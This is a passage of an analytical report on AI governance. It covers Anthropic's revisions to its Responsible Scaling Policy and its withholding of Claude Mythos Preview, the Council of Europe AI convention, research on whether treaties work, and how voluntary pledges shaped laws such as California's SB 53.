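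Anthropic could also see regulation coming. The European Union had passed its AI Act a year before Opus 4 was released, so a company that expected to sell models in Europe had a reason to prepare. A reasonable reading is that Anthropic would have added some protection against weapons misuse anyway, and that its policy led it to do so earlier or more thoroughly. Nobody outside the company can tell how much difference the policy made.

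### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public promise not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

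The main reason Anthropic gave was competition. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. Anthropic also reversed part of its 2023 position, which was that the risks of other companies' models did not excuse the risks of its own.

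In the announcement, Anthropic also gave as a reason that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still unclear, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

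Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments moved slowly and prioritised competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards Anthropic had planned for later levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve. The announcement cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that RAND's highest security standard was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

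*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, gives the most balanced outside assessment. Their first reaction was rather negative. They thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a release without adequate safeguards would no longer break a well-known promise. An actual pause would also have warned governments more convincingly than a report in which the company calls the risk too high but releases the model anyway.

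They were less worried than some critics because they had never thought a pause likely. They also pointed out that the 2023 commitment had an escape clause in a footnote. It let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a much broader clause, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic promised to press the US government to regulate.

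Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's rewrite of its policy partly as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and could relax them if competitors fell short. Under the new one, it starts from weaker future safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Existing safeguards, including those of ASL-3, stayed in place. But the higher security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing model weights, is now only a recommendation Anthropic makes for the whole industry.

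Williams and Freund came to a more positive view after studying the details. Anthropic promised to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. It also promised to publish a list of safety goals and to try seriously to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost was similar. Williams and Freund preferred an honest, weaker promise to a strong one the company would not keep, but they still criticised Anthropic for setting its own goals and judging its own progress.

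The old commitment also gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice danger. Anthropic decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, and declaring that it had could lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause. When tests were ambiguous, the company could often have argued honestly that the model had not crossed the threshold. Any if-then commitment has this weakness when the company that makes it also decides whether the condition has been met.

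Anthropic has repeatedly loosened its policy when its models were close to a threshold. In March 2025, two months before it activated ASL-3, it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next level before developing ASL-3 models. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. On 10 February 2026, it said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Reaching that threshold would have required a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a more demanding one and dropped the requirement.

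Anthropic gave a reason each time. It argued, for example, that ASL-3 mainly concerned misuse by large numbers of people, which is more likely to follow from a jailbreak than from theft by an insider. A company also learns most about a threshold when it gets close to it. But critics had noticed the pattern by May 2025, when *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* complained that the company was weakening its promises just as they came into use. The pattern also fits Downs and colleagues' prediction that, without enforcement, promises last only while they are easy to keep. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it had managed "at reasonable costs", and gave up the promise that might have made it lose its position in the market.

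### The versions since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and none of the revisions restored the general commitment to pause.

| Version | In effect from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Makes clear that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
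| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the threshold for automated AI research; requires Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from a published risk report |

The trust, which is independent of ordinary shareholders, gives outsiders a little more influence over how the company judges itself. The change to the threshold for automated AI research has the opposite effect. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company promises to delay development or release only when it has a clear lead in developing a "highly capable" model, or when every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

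A model counts as highly capable only once it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Under version 3.4, AI tools could make progress dramatically faster than it would be without them and still not cross the threshold, as long as overall progress was not speeding up. The remaining promise to delay might therefore apply later than a reader of version 3.0 would have expected. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. Anthropic's policy page, updated on 2 December, still listed version 3.4 as the latest (Anthropic, 2026).

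Anthropic has met some of its new safety goals early. It planned to build an internal system by 1 January 2027 that would outperform all the participants in its reward programme at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on 6 October 2026, although the research was difficult and it had been only moderately confident of success. Another goal, to launch ambitious security research projects, took less than two months to meet. Such goals can produce useful work, but a company that sets its own goals can choose ones it expects to reach.

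### Claude Mythos Preview: a pledge or a new decision?

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but could not tell how much better it was at finding them in practice.

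No threshold in Anthropic's policy required this restriction. The table of dangerous capabilities in version 3.0 covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not hacking, and version 3.1 did not add it. According to Williams and Freund, the rewrite removed the policy's references to cyber operations without explanation, possibly because Anthropic no longer thought they were likely to cause a catastrophe. The older versions had listed hacking only as an ability under assessment, with no fixed safeguards, so keeping the old wording would probably not have required the restriction either.

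The White House signatories agreed to test whether their models helped users find and exploit software flaws, which is how a company would discover a model that could do this. The Seoul signatories agreed not to release a model if they could not keep severe risks below certain thresholds, but each company chose its own thresholds, and Anthropic had none for hacking.

The restriction was therefore a new decision, though earlier promises may have made it easier. Anthropic had employed people to test for dangerous abilities, appointed an official to oversee the policy and got its staff used to the idea that safety could delay a launch. Its October 2024 plans for ASL-3 also described a system for giving trusted partners different access from the general public, and Project Glasswing used a similar idea for a different risk.

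Anthropic also had reasons to restrict its model that had nothing to do with pledges. If criminals had used the model to attack hospitals or banks, the company would have faced lawsuits, angry customers and probably government action. A company can also gain from announcing that a model is too powerful to release, because this advertises it. These motives make the restriction weak evidence that pledges work, though they do not make it less useful.

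The restriction gave defenders a head start of about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's yearly report on its public mission (2026) says that defenders used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. The figure, from the report's foreword, covers Claude as a whole and does not separate the contribution of Mythos Preview. The flaws also remain a risk until someone fixes them.

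Anthropic showed restraint again that November by pausing general releases of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It made both decisions after dropping its commitment to pause. A company can evidently hold back a model without having promised to, but it can also reverse the decision without breaking its word.

### How good is the evidence for each effect?

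| Possible effect | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gave its models stronger protection against weapons misuse from May 2025 | Shown | Its published reports, and FAR.AI's test of a later model |
| Dedicated safeguards can make biological misuse take much longer | Shown | AISI's comparisons between and within models |
| Anthropic's policy made its safeguards earlier or more thorough | Plausible | The company's statement, its 2024 plans and the scope of the classifiers |
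| The policy led other companies to adopt frameworks or safeguards | Plausible | The order of events and Anthropic's own account |
| Work done under the policy helped Anthropic restrict Mythos Preview | Plausible | Similar access rules in its 2024 plans |
| The commitment to pause changed a decision to train or release a model | Unshown | Anthropic's 2026 review of the policy gives no example |
| Pledges prevented attacks or accidents | Unshown | No study compares harm with and without them |

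The effect on other companies could matter more than the effect on Anthropic. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published one after eight months. Anthropic takes some credit for this "race to the top". But at least some of the pressure came from the British government, which was urging companies to adopt such policies at the time of the Bletchley summit.

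Companies can also copy each other when they weaken their pledges. Williams and Freund feared that competitors would use Anthropic's version 3.0 as an excuse to do the same. Two months after it appeared, Meta dropped its own rule against releasing high-risk models. The timing suggests a connection, but no public evidence shows that Meta was following Anthropic.

Fewer attacks would be the best evidence of reduced risk, but the catastrophes these policies address are so rare that a few years without one prove little. An attacker blocked by Claude's classifiers can also try a commercial model with weaker protection or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. AISI found that open-weight models are particularly hard to protect against misuse, and that companies have made less progress with them. Claude's safeguards therefore reduce the overall risk most when Claude can give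 dangerous help that less protected models cannot.

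## What have the treaty and the intergovernmental principles achieved?

The Council of Europe convention was not yet in force in October 2026, so no government can yet have complied with or violated it. But it has shaped plans for legislation in Switzerland, and lawmakers have copied the OECD's definition of an AI system into binding texts. No public evidence shows that the convention or the soft-law texts have made frontier AI safer. Even if it were in force, the convention would do little about the most severe risks, because it is mainly a human rights treaty about how public authorities use AI.

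### What the convention requires

Under the text published by the Council of Europe, each party to the treaty must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting on their behalf, respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. The duty still applies, for example, when a tax office hires a contractor to run its fraud-detection system. Governments choose their own laws or other measures to meet this duty, and these can be lighter where harm is less likely or less severe.

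According to the Council of Europe's own explanatory report, the convention aims to make public and private actors comply with the human rights obligations each party already has. It therefore creates few new rights and mostly requires governments to apply existing ones to AI.

The convention sets out seven principles: human dignity, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. Some are firmer than others. Each party must have measures to protect privacy, but it only has to promote reliability "as appropriate".

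The articles on remedies are more concrete. If an agency relies on an AI system to refuse someone a benefit, the government must have measures to ensure that the agency documents how it uses the system, that the person can get enough information to contest the decision, and that they can complain to a competent authority. Governments must also try to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. But a party must provide remedies only to the extent that its other international obligations require them, and in a way that is consistent with its own legal system.

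Governments must also have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. These include monitoring, keeping records and, "where appropriate", testing a system before its first use and after significant changes. The Seoul pledge gives companies similar discretion.

The convention is even looser on national security. A party does not have to apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, but must still conduct them in line with international law. The convention does not cover national defence.

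Once the convention is in force, representatives of the parties will meet as a Conference of the Parties. They can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and propose amendments. Each party must report to the conference on what it has done, in a format the conference chooses, but the conference cannot fine anyone. If two parties disagree about what the convention means, they must settle it by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

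### What have governments decided about private companies?

Each party must address the risks from private companies' AI, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. By October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database showed three such declarations.

| Signatory | Declared | Position on private companies | Law named |
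|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | On signing, September 2024 | Will apply the principles and obligations to them | None |
| Ukraine | On signing, May 2025 | Will take other appropriate measures | None |
| EU | On ratifying, May 2026 | Will apply the principles and obligations to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the EU | AI Act |

Norway's declaration was the shortest and made the broadest promise. Ukraine named no measures and gave no date, which left it free to decide both later. The EU's declaration was the most specific, because anyone can look up what the AI Act requires of companies. A party can amend its declaration at any time.

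The other 18 signatories had not declared a choice, and they can wait until they ratify. They include the United States, whose declaration would matter most for frontier AI because most of the leading AI companies are based there.

The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, welcomed the draft convention but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* called this a potentially significant loophole. The Lund University legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova argues that the convention's scope makes sense only when one considers that governments negotiated it at the Council of Europe. The Council's human rights treaties bind states, and they affect companies mainly through the requirements each state imposes.

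### What does the treaty add to the AI Act?

The European Commission (2025) proposed that the EU join the convention and implement it exclusively through existing EU law, according to the proposed decision reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025). The AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce severe risks, and it enforces this with fines. Ratification therefore changed almost nothing for companies operating in the EU.

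The convention could still make the AI Act harder to weaken. Once the convention is in force, the EU would breach international law if it repealed the rules it relies on to comply with it without adequately replacing them. This protection is limited because many different laws could satisfy the convention's general principles. In November 2025, for example, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The convention sets no deadline for such rules, so the proposal was compatible with joining it.

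The treaty also has less to add in many signatory countries than the number of signatures suggests. Of the 15 Council of Europe member states on the list, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein adopt most EU single-market law through the European Economic Area. Seven more (Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine) are candidates for EU membership and would have to adopt the AI Act before joining. The convention could be the main outside source of AI rules for the remaining five member states and for five countries outside the Council.

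Switzerland is one of them, and it offers the best evidence that the convention has changed a government's plans. In February 2025, the Swiss government decided to ratify the convention and change Swiss law as needed, instead of copying the AI Act. It ordered a draft bill by the end of 2026 on matters such as transparency, data protection, discrimination and oversight. That bill would still have to go through several steps before it changed how anyone uses AI. Switzerland might have legislated on AI anyway, but the convention influenced the kind of law it set out to write.

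### Would the convention cover severe risks from frontier AI?

The convention does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI systems. It has no capability thresholds and does not require anyone to protect model weights. A government that wanted to use it against such risks would have to argue from its general duties. For example, a catastrophe would violate the right to life, so a party could read the risk management article as requiring it to assess and reduce the risk of one.

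Such an argument would be strongest for models already in use. The convention exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights. Training a dangerous model would therefore usually fall outside the convention. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a model that a company uses internally but does not sell. A government could argue that the company has made the model available to its own staff, and the company could reply that the model is still in development.

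One duty applies to research despite the exemption. Parties must, "as appropriate", share information about AI that could significantly affect human rights, including risks that arise in research and in the private sector. If a British institute found a dangerous ability in an unreleased model, this duty would give the UK a reason to warn the other parties. It resembles the duty to report nuclear accidents that governments agreed after Chernobyl, but is much vaguer because each party judges what is relevant.

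The convention also requires parties to assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but only uses they already consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It does not require them to impose either. The article concerns uses, such as a form of surveillance, so it would not fit a ban on training models above a certain capability.

The Seoul pledge is more ambitious than the convention on these risks. Many companies kept it poorly, but governments that ratify the convention will have made no comparable promise. Unlike the pledge, however, the convention covers people who are refused a benefit or misidentified by a public authority's system.

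### Do treaties work?

The largest attempt to answer this question found that most treaties do not achieve their aims. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, reviewed the quantitative research on treaties involving more than two countries. Hoffman wrote in *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, published by Democracy Without Borders, that the work took ten years. The team searched 11 databases, examined 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects.

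Only about 82 of these gave enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically, his co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus in *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the analysis covered 53 treaties. The researchers divided each estimate by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, to get a Z-statistic. This let them compare outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, and test which features of a treaty were associated with better results.

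Trade and finance treaties consistently had the effects governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security showed no significant effect in the intended direction. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for diplomatic credit while facing few consequences if they ignore them.

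Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results. A treaty counted as having enforcement if a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific consequence, such as a financial sanction or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries also tended to do better, perhaps because large groups have to weaken the text to reach consensus.

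The AI convention has the features of a treaty that is unlikely to work. It concerns human rights, was negotiated by 57 states and the EU, and relies on reporting and national oversight. Its conference can restrict the participation of a country expelled from the Council of Europe for seriously violating the Council's basic principles, but there is no comparable penalty for breaking the convention itself. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties of this kind are unlikely to be worth the considerable effort they take.

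Independently of the convention, people can already take any Council of Europe member state to the European Court of Human Rights for violating their rights, whether or not AI played a part. The court also consults other treaties when it interprets those rights. In a 2008 case against Turkey, it took account of treaty provisions Turkey had not accepted. It could use the AI convention the same way, even in cases against member states that have not ratified it. Americans, Canadians and Japanese cannot take their own governments to the court.

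### How much can the meta-analysis show?

The team planned its main comparisons in advance, which makes it less likely that it picked only the most striking results. Its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed analyses by policy area, type of enforcement, number of countries and study design. The protocol counted "naming and shaming" as a possible form of enforcement, but Poirier later gave a narrower definition. The difference matters for the AI convention because public criticism would be the main pressure on a government that ignored its duties.

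Poirier and Hoffman accept that some treaties may have benefits that researchers have not studied rigorously enough to detect. Their analysis covers 53 of the world's more than 250,000 treaties, those that attracted quantitative research with usable results. A Z-statistic also depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Trade economists tend to have a lot of data, which could exaggerate the difference between trade treaties and the rest.

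An average can also hide successes, such as the Montreal Protocol in the environmental group. A negotiator drafting an AI treaty would learn more from the features of such exceptions than from the average for all environmental treaties.

The hardest problem is selection bias, because governments choose which treaties to join. Those that join may already have been improving, or may want to deflect criticism. In 2005, political scientists debated whether treaties change governments' behaviour or merely attract governments that would behave that way regardless. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) accepted that selection bias was a real problem, but argued that a treaty can both attract such governments and constrain them. Many of the 82 studies share this bias, so combining them does not remove it.

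Other research casts doubt on the finding that reporting has no effect. *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Simmons and Creamer, 2019) examines the reports that governments submit under the UN Convention against Torture. *The Proof Is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2019) reports that research has linked such reporting to better human rights practices. Creamer and Simmons also found a significant positive effect on women's rights, according to *The Future of Human Rights Scholarship* (2018).

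In the same collection, Adam Chilton and Eric Posner criticised the statistics behind many of the positive findings about human rights treaties. Nearly every country has ratified most of these treaties, and rights have improved over time in any case, so researchers can easily mistake a general trend for the effect of a treaty. Researchers therefore disagree about whether the kind of mechanism the AI convention depends on works. If Creamer and Simmons are right, the reports that parties must submit could be the convention's most useful feature, provided the conference asks demanding questions about them.

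The Global Strategy Lab (2026), Hoffman's own research group, listed inconsistent data between countries, different understandings of compliance and the lack of a counterfactual as common challenges in this field.

### Can a treaty have effects before it is in force?

Hoffman and colleagues found the largest effects in studies that measured from the time countries signed. Effects were much smaller when measured from ratification, and there were none when measured from entry into force. They suggest that governments change through socialisation, in which officials absorb shared expectations while they negotiate and while their countries receive public attention. In Nautilus, Poirier argued that the negotiations might matter more than enforcing the law several years later.

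If that is right, the AI convention may already have had most of the effect it will have, and the missing ratifications matter less than lawyers would expect. Switzerland's decision fits this account, since its government planned legislation around a treaty that bound nobody. The United States is a counterexample, because American officials helped negotiate the text and signed it in September 2024, but the following January a new president revoked the government's main executive order on AI safety. Negotiations mostly influence the diplomats and ministry lawyers who take part, and an election can replace the people they report to.

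The timing may also reflect selection as much as socialisation, because governments often sign a treaty when they already favour the policy. A study that measures from signature may therefore pick up changes that were already under way. Ratification still matters, because a country that never ratifies can abandon the policy without breaking a treaty.

Socialisation would also weaken the case for choosing a treaty over soft law. If most of the benefit comes from governments discussing a problem and agreeing on norms, they could get much of it by negotiating a declaration in a few months. The meta-analysis did not test this, because it did not compare treaties with non-binding agreements.

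### How an OECD definition became law

The best-documented effect of the soft-law texts concerns the definition of an AI system, which the OECD included in its 2019 principles and revised in November 2023. The revised version defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

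The Council of Europe's negotiators adopted this definition almost word for word, changing "can influence" to "may influence", and credited the OECD in their explanatory report. The AI Act's definition has the same main elements in a slightly different order, and according to the Act's introductory text, it should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations.

This case is unusual because we know what EU lawmakers might have used instead. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI as software developed with techniques on an attached list, which would have needed updating as methods changed. The final law dropped the list. But the OECD was revising its own text while the EU and the Council of Europe were negotiating theirs, so the influence probably went in both directions.

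A common definition lets a company selling in several countries check once whether its product counts as AI, and lets governments compare their rules more easily. But a definition determines which systems a rule covers and does not make them safer, so the OECD's clearest success is in helping others write rules.

### What have the G7, UNESCO and the UN produced?

The G7's code of conduct has led companies to publish reports. The OECD's first analysis of them, in September 2025, covered 20 organisations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, but Meta and xAI did not. Participants answer the same questions, including how they identify risks, protect their systems and handle incidents, so their answers are easier to compare than the safety frameworks, which each company organises in its own way.

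The scheme has no audit and no penalty for staying out or answering incompletely. A report is evidence that a company complied with a request to report, but much weaker evidence that the code changed what the company does. Several of the largest participants had already described their practices in safety frameworks, so the scheme probably added more information about the smaller firms and the Japanese companies, many of which had published less.

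UNESCO has concentrated on helping governments apply its recommendation. It developed a method for assessing whether a country has the laws, skills and institutions to govern AI, and dozens of governments have used it. This can help a ministry that has few AI specialists. The recommendation's effect on laws is harder to trace. For example, it opposes the use of AI for social scoring, and the AI Act bans some forms of it, but the Commission had proposed that ban in April 2021, seven months before UNESCO adopted the recommendation.

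The UN's scientific panel has had the least time to achieve anything. The General Assembly appointed its members only in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel's main task is to summarize existing research each year. Its first summary was due at the Global Dialogue that July, too late to have a measurable effect on laws or companies by the end of the year. The summaries must be relevant to policy without recommending particular policies, and they exclude military uses of AI.

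The panel also partly duplicates earlier work. At Bletchley, governments backed a scientific summary that became the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025, before the General Assembly created the panel. But governments that had no part in the Bletchley process helped set up the panel, so they may find its conclusions harder to dismiss as the views of a few rich countries. This will help only if they use the panel's reports when they make policy.

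### What did the extra years buy?

The convention's main advantage over a pledge is meant to be its binding force, but in October 2026 it was not binding in practice. The experience with tobacco shows how that force could be valuable later. According to *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty was crucial when Uruguay defended its tobacco rules in a legal challenge. A government facing a similar claim from an AI company could cite the convention to show that its rules follow an international obligation.

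The tobacco treaty also shows how slowly such benefits can arrive. Like the AI convention, it is a framework to which governments can add more specific agreements. The first of these, on illicit trade, was adopted in 2012 and entered into force in 2018. If governments added rules on frontier AI to the AI convention and took as long to ratify them, most of the models they had in mind would be obsolete before the rules applied.

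The convention has more legitimacy than a corporate pledge, and some of that legitimacy already exists. Governments wrote it, and most need parliamentary approval to ratify it, whereas companies and officials settled the Seoul text in private. But the negotiators narrowed this difference by moving the drafting into sessions that excluded civil society groups, reportedly at the request of the United States.

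The soft-law texts mostly have wider membership than the treaty. The 193 states that were then members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation, although the United States was not among them. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the 11 other countries that took part in the negotiations can currently sign the convention. The Council can invite others, such as India or Brazil, only once the convention is in force and if every party agrees, so slow ratification also keeps the treaty from expanding beyond this group.

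The longer negotiations produced content that the pledges lack, above all the rights to information, complaint and a remedy. No one can yet rely on the convention to claim these rights. In countries such as Switzerland, people may first gain them through national laws that their governments write in order to ratify the convention.

The Council of Europe has also turned to quicker tools. In October 2026, it announced a cooperation agreement with Microsoft on human rights and AI (Council of Europe, 2026). Companies cannot join the convention, but such an agreement lets the organisation work with one directly while it waits for governments to ratify.

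## Do voluntary pledges lead to binding rules or delay them?

The safety frameworks that AI companies began publishing in 2023 became the model for laws in California and New York and for the European Union's detailed rules on advanced AI. But the state laws mainly require a company to publish a safety policy and follow it, and let the company decide how safe its models must be. Legislators in both states had first passed stricter bills that their governors would not accept. Congress had passed no comparable law by early December 2026. When the federal government acted against two of Anthropic's models in June of that year, it used export controls.

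### How a practice becomes a legal duty

Wildeford, writing from the Paris summit in February 2025, argued that voluntary commitments are a normal early stage of regulation. A company first writes its own policy, as Anthropic did in 2023. Governments and companies then agree on shared goals, as they did at the White House and in Seoul. Companies work out how to meet the goals, and the methods that work become standard practice. If some companies ignore these practices or the practices prove too weak, lawmakers can make them compulsory and add further requirements.

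Wildeford sees an advantage in starting with voluntary commitments, because untested rules can go wrong. His example is America's National Environmental Policy Act, whose full reviews can take more than four years and have held up clean-energy projects. His main precedent is aviation, where airlines adopted technical standards through their trade associations and federal regulators later built on them. But American passenger airlines were only a few years old when Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926. The industry itself had lobbied for the law, which led to pilot licences and safety certificates for aircraft.

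Courts can also turn a practice into a duty without a new law. A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and judges often decide what was reasonable by looking at what similar companies do. Wildeford draws on a paper by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, which describes three ways an AI developer might become liable. The developer could carelessly let a computer worm loose, its system could pursue a goal in a harmful way, or the developer could fail to take reasonable precautions against misuse. If most leading developers screen requests for help with biological weapons, a developer that does not will find it harder to argue that it was careful.

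A court can hold a company liable for not taking a precaution even if the precaution isn't universal in its industry. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable after barges sank in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. At least one tug line already supplied radios, and Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices. AI companies therefore cannot protect themselves from liability just by all promising very little. But a lawsuit comes only after the harm, and the claimant has to prove that the missing precaution caused it.

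Wildeford raised the main objections to this route himself. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law only after a dam at Austin collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people. After an AI catastrophe, lawmakers might not get a second chance. Companies may also build far more capable models while a practice is still becoming standard. He concluded that voluntary commitments are useful for now but probably need to become binding.

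### How a pledge can hold off a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how voluntary action by companies can prevent binding rules. In the model, people who want a law have to spend time and money campaigning for it, so companies can prevent the law by improving their behaviour just enough that it is no longer worth the effort. Suppose a strict law would be worth 100 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 30. If companies voluntarily provide benefits worth 75, the law would add only 25, so nobody campaigns.

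In this invented example, the public gains 75 from the companies' voluntary action and 70 from the law after the cost of the campaign, so forestalling a law is not always harmful. The economists also found that companies cut toxic emissions more in American states where conservation groups had more members, which suggests that companies do more when the threat of regulation is stronger.

The public benefits from a voluntary pledge only if the company keeps it. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* makes the same point about "greenwashing", and adds that the benefits may still be smaller than those of government regulation. An AI pledge carries an extra risk because a company can withdraw it after the campaign for a law has disbanded, and campaigners would then have to organise all over again.

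*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models how companies, activists and a regulator respond to one another over time. In the model, self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delays. The savings might justify the wait in a slowly changing industry, but delay is a bigger problem for frontier AI because the models a law was meant to cover may be obsolete before it passes.

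In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether companies' voluntary environmental programmes weaken the demand for law. They ran experiments on three groups that push for environmental rules: voters, government officials, and activists reached with help from the conservation organisation Audubon. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

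Several Seoul signatories never published a framework, so that last finding suggests a weaker effect for AI than if all of them had. The experiments also measured attitudes to environmental rules, so they cannot show how a legislator would vote on an AI bill under pressure from companies, campaigners and a governor.

### What did the new laws make compulsory?

The table counts from September 2023, when Anthropic published the first safety framework.

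| Rules | Duties begin | Maximum penalty | Time since the first framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 22 months to the duties, 34 to the fines |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | 27 months |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 39 months |

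California's SB 53 went from a proposal to a legal duty in less than a year. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect three months later, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The New Delhi signatories will probably take longer than that to publish their data on AI use.

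The legislature's reasons for passing the law closely match Wildeford's account. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lawmakers found that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. This also fits Malhotra and colleagues' finding, since the companies that held back gave lawmakers an argument for binding rules.

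SB 53 applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Their frameworks must cover ten subjects, including outside assessments, the security of model weights and the risks of models used only internally. The next table compares some of the law's requirements with the White House and Seoul pledges.

| Subject | Voluntary promise | SB 53 |
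|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one | Publish one and comply with it |
| Changes to the framework | Explain them in public | Publish the new version and the reasons within 30 days |
| Reports on new models | Publish them, with no deadline | Publish them before or at release |
| Risk thresholds | Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Describe how the company defines and assesses dangerous capabilities |
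| Models whose risks are too high | Do not develop or release them | No general ban; the company must follow its own framework |
| Serious incidents | Share information about risks | Report them to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

SB 53 is stricter than the pledges on procedure. Publishing a safety report weeks after a model's release, as Google and xAI did in 2025, would now break the law if the model were covered. A company that revised its framework without giving reasons, as xAI repeatedly did, could also be penalized if the change was significant.

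But SB 53 drops the most demanding promise in the Seoul pledge. California can fine a company for breaking a strict policy but has no comparable power over a company that writes a lax one, so lawyers have a reason to keep the wording vague. A company can also put its legal duties and its public ambitions in separate documents. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory obligations in addition to its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. Promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy could still have legal weight, because SB 53 forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

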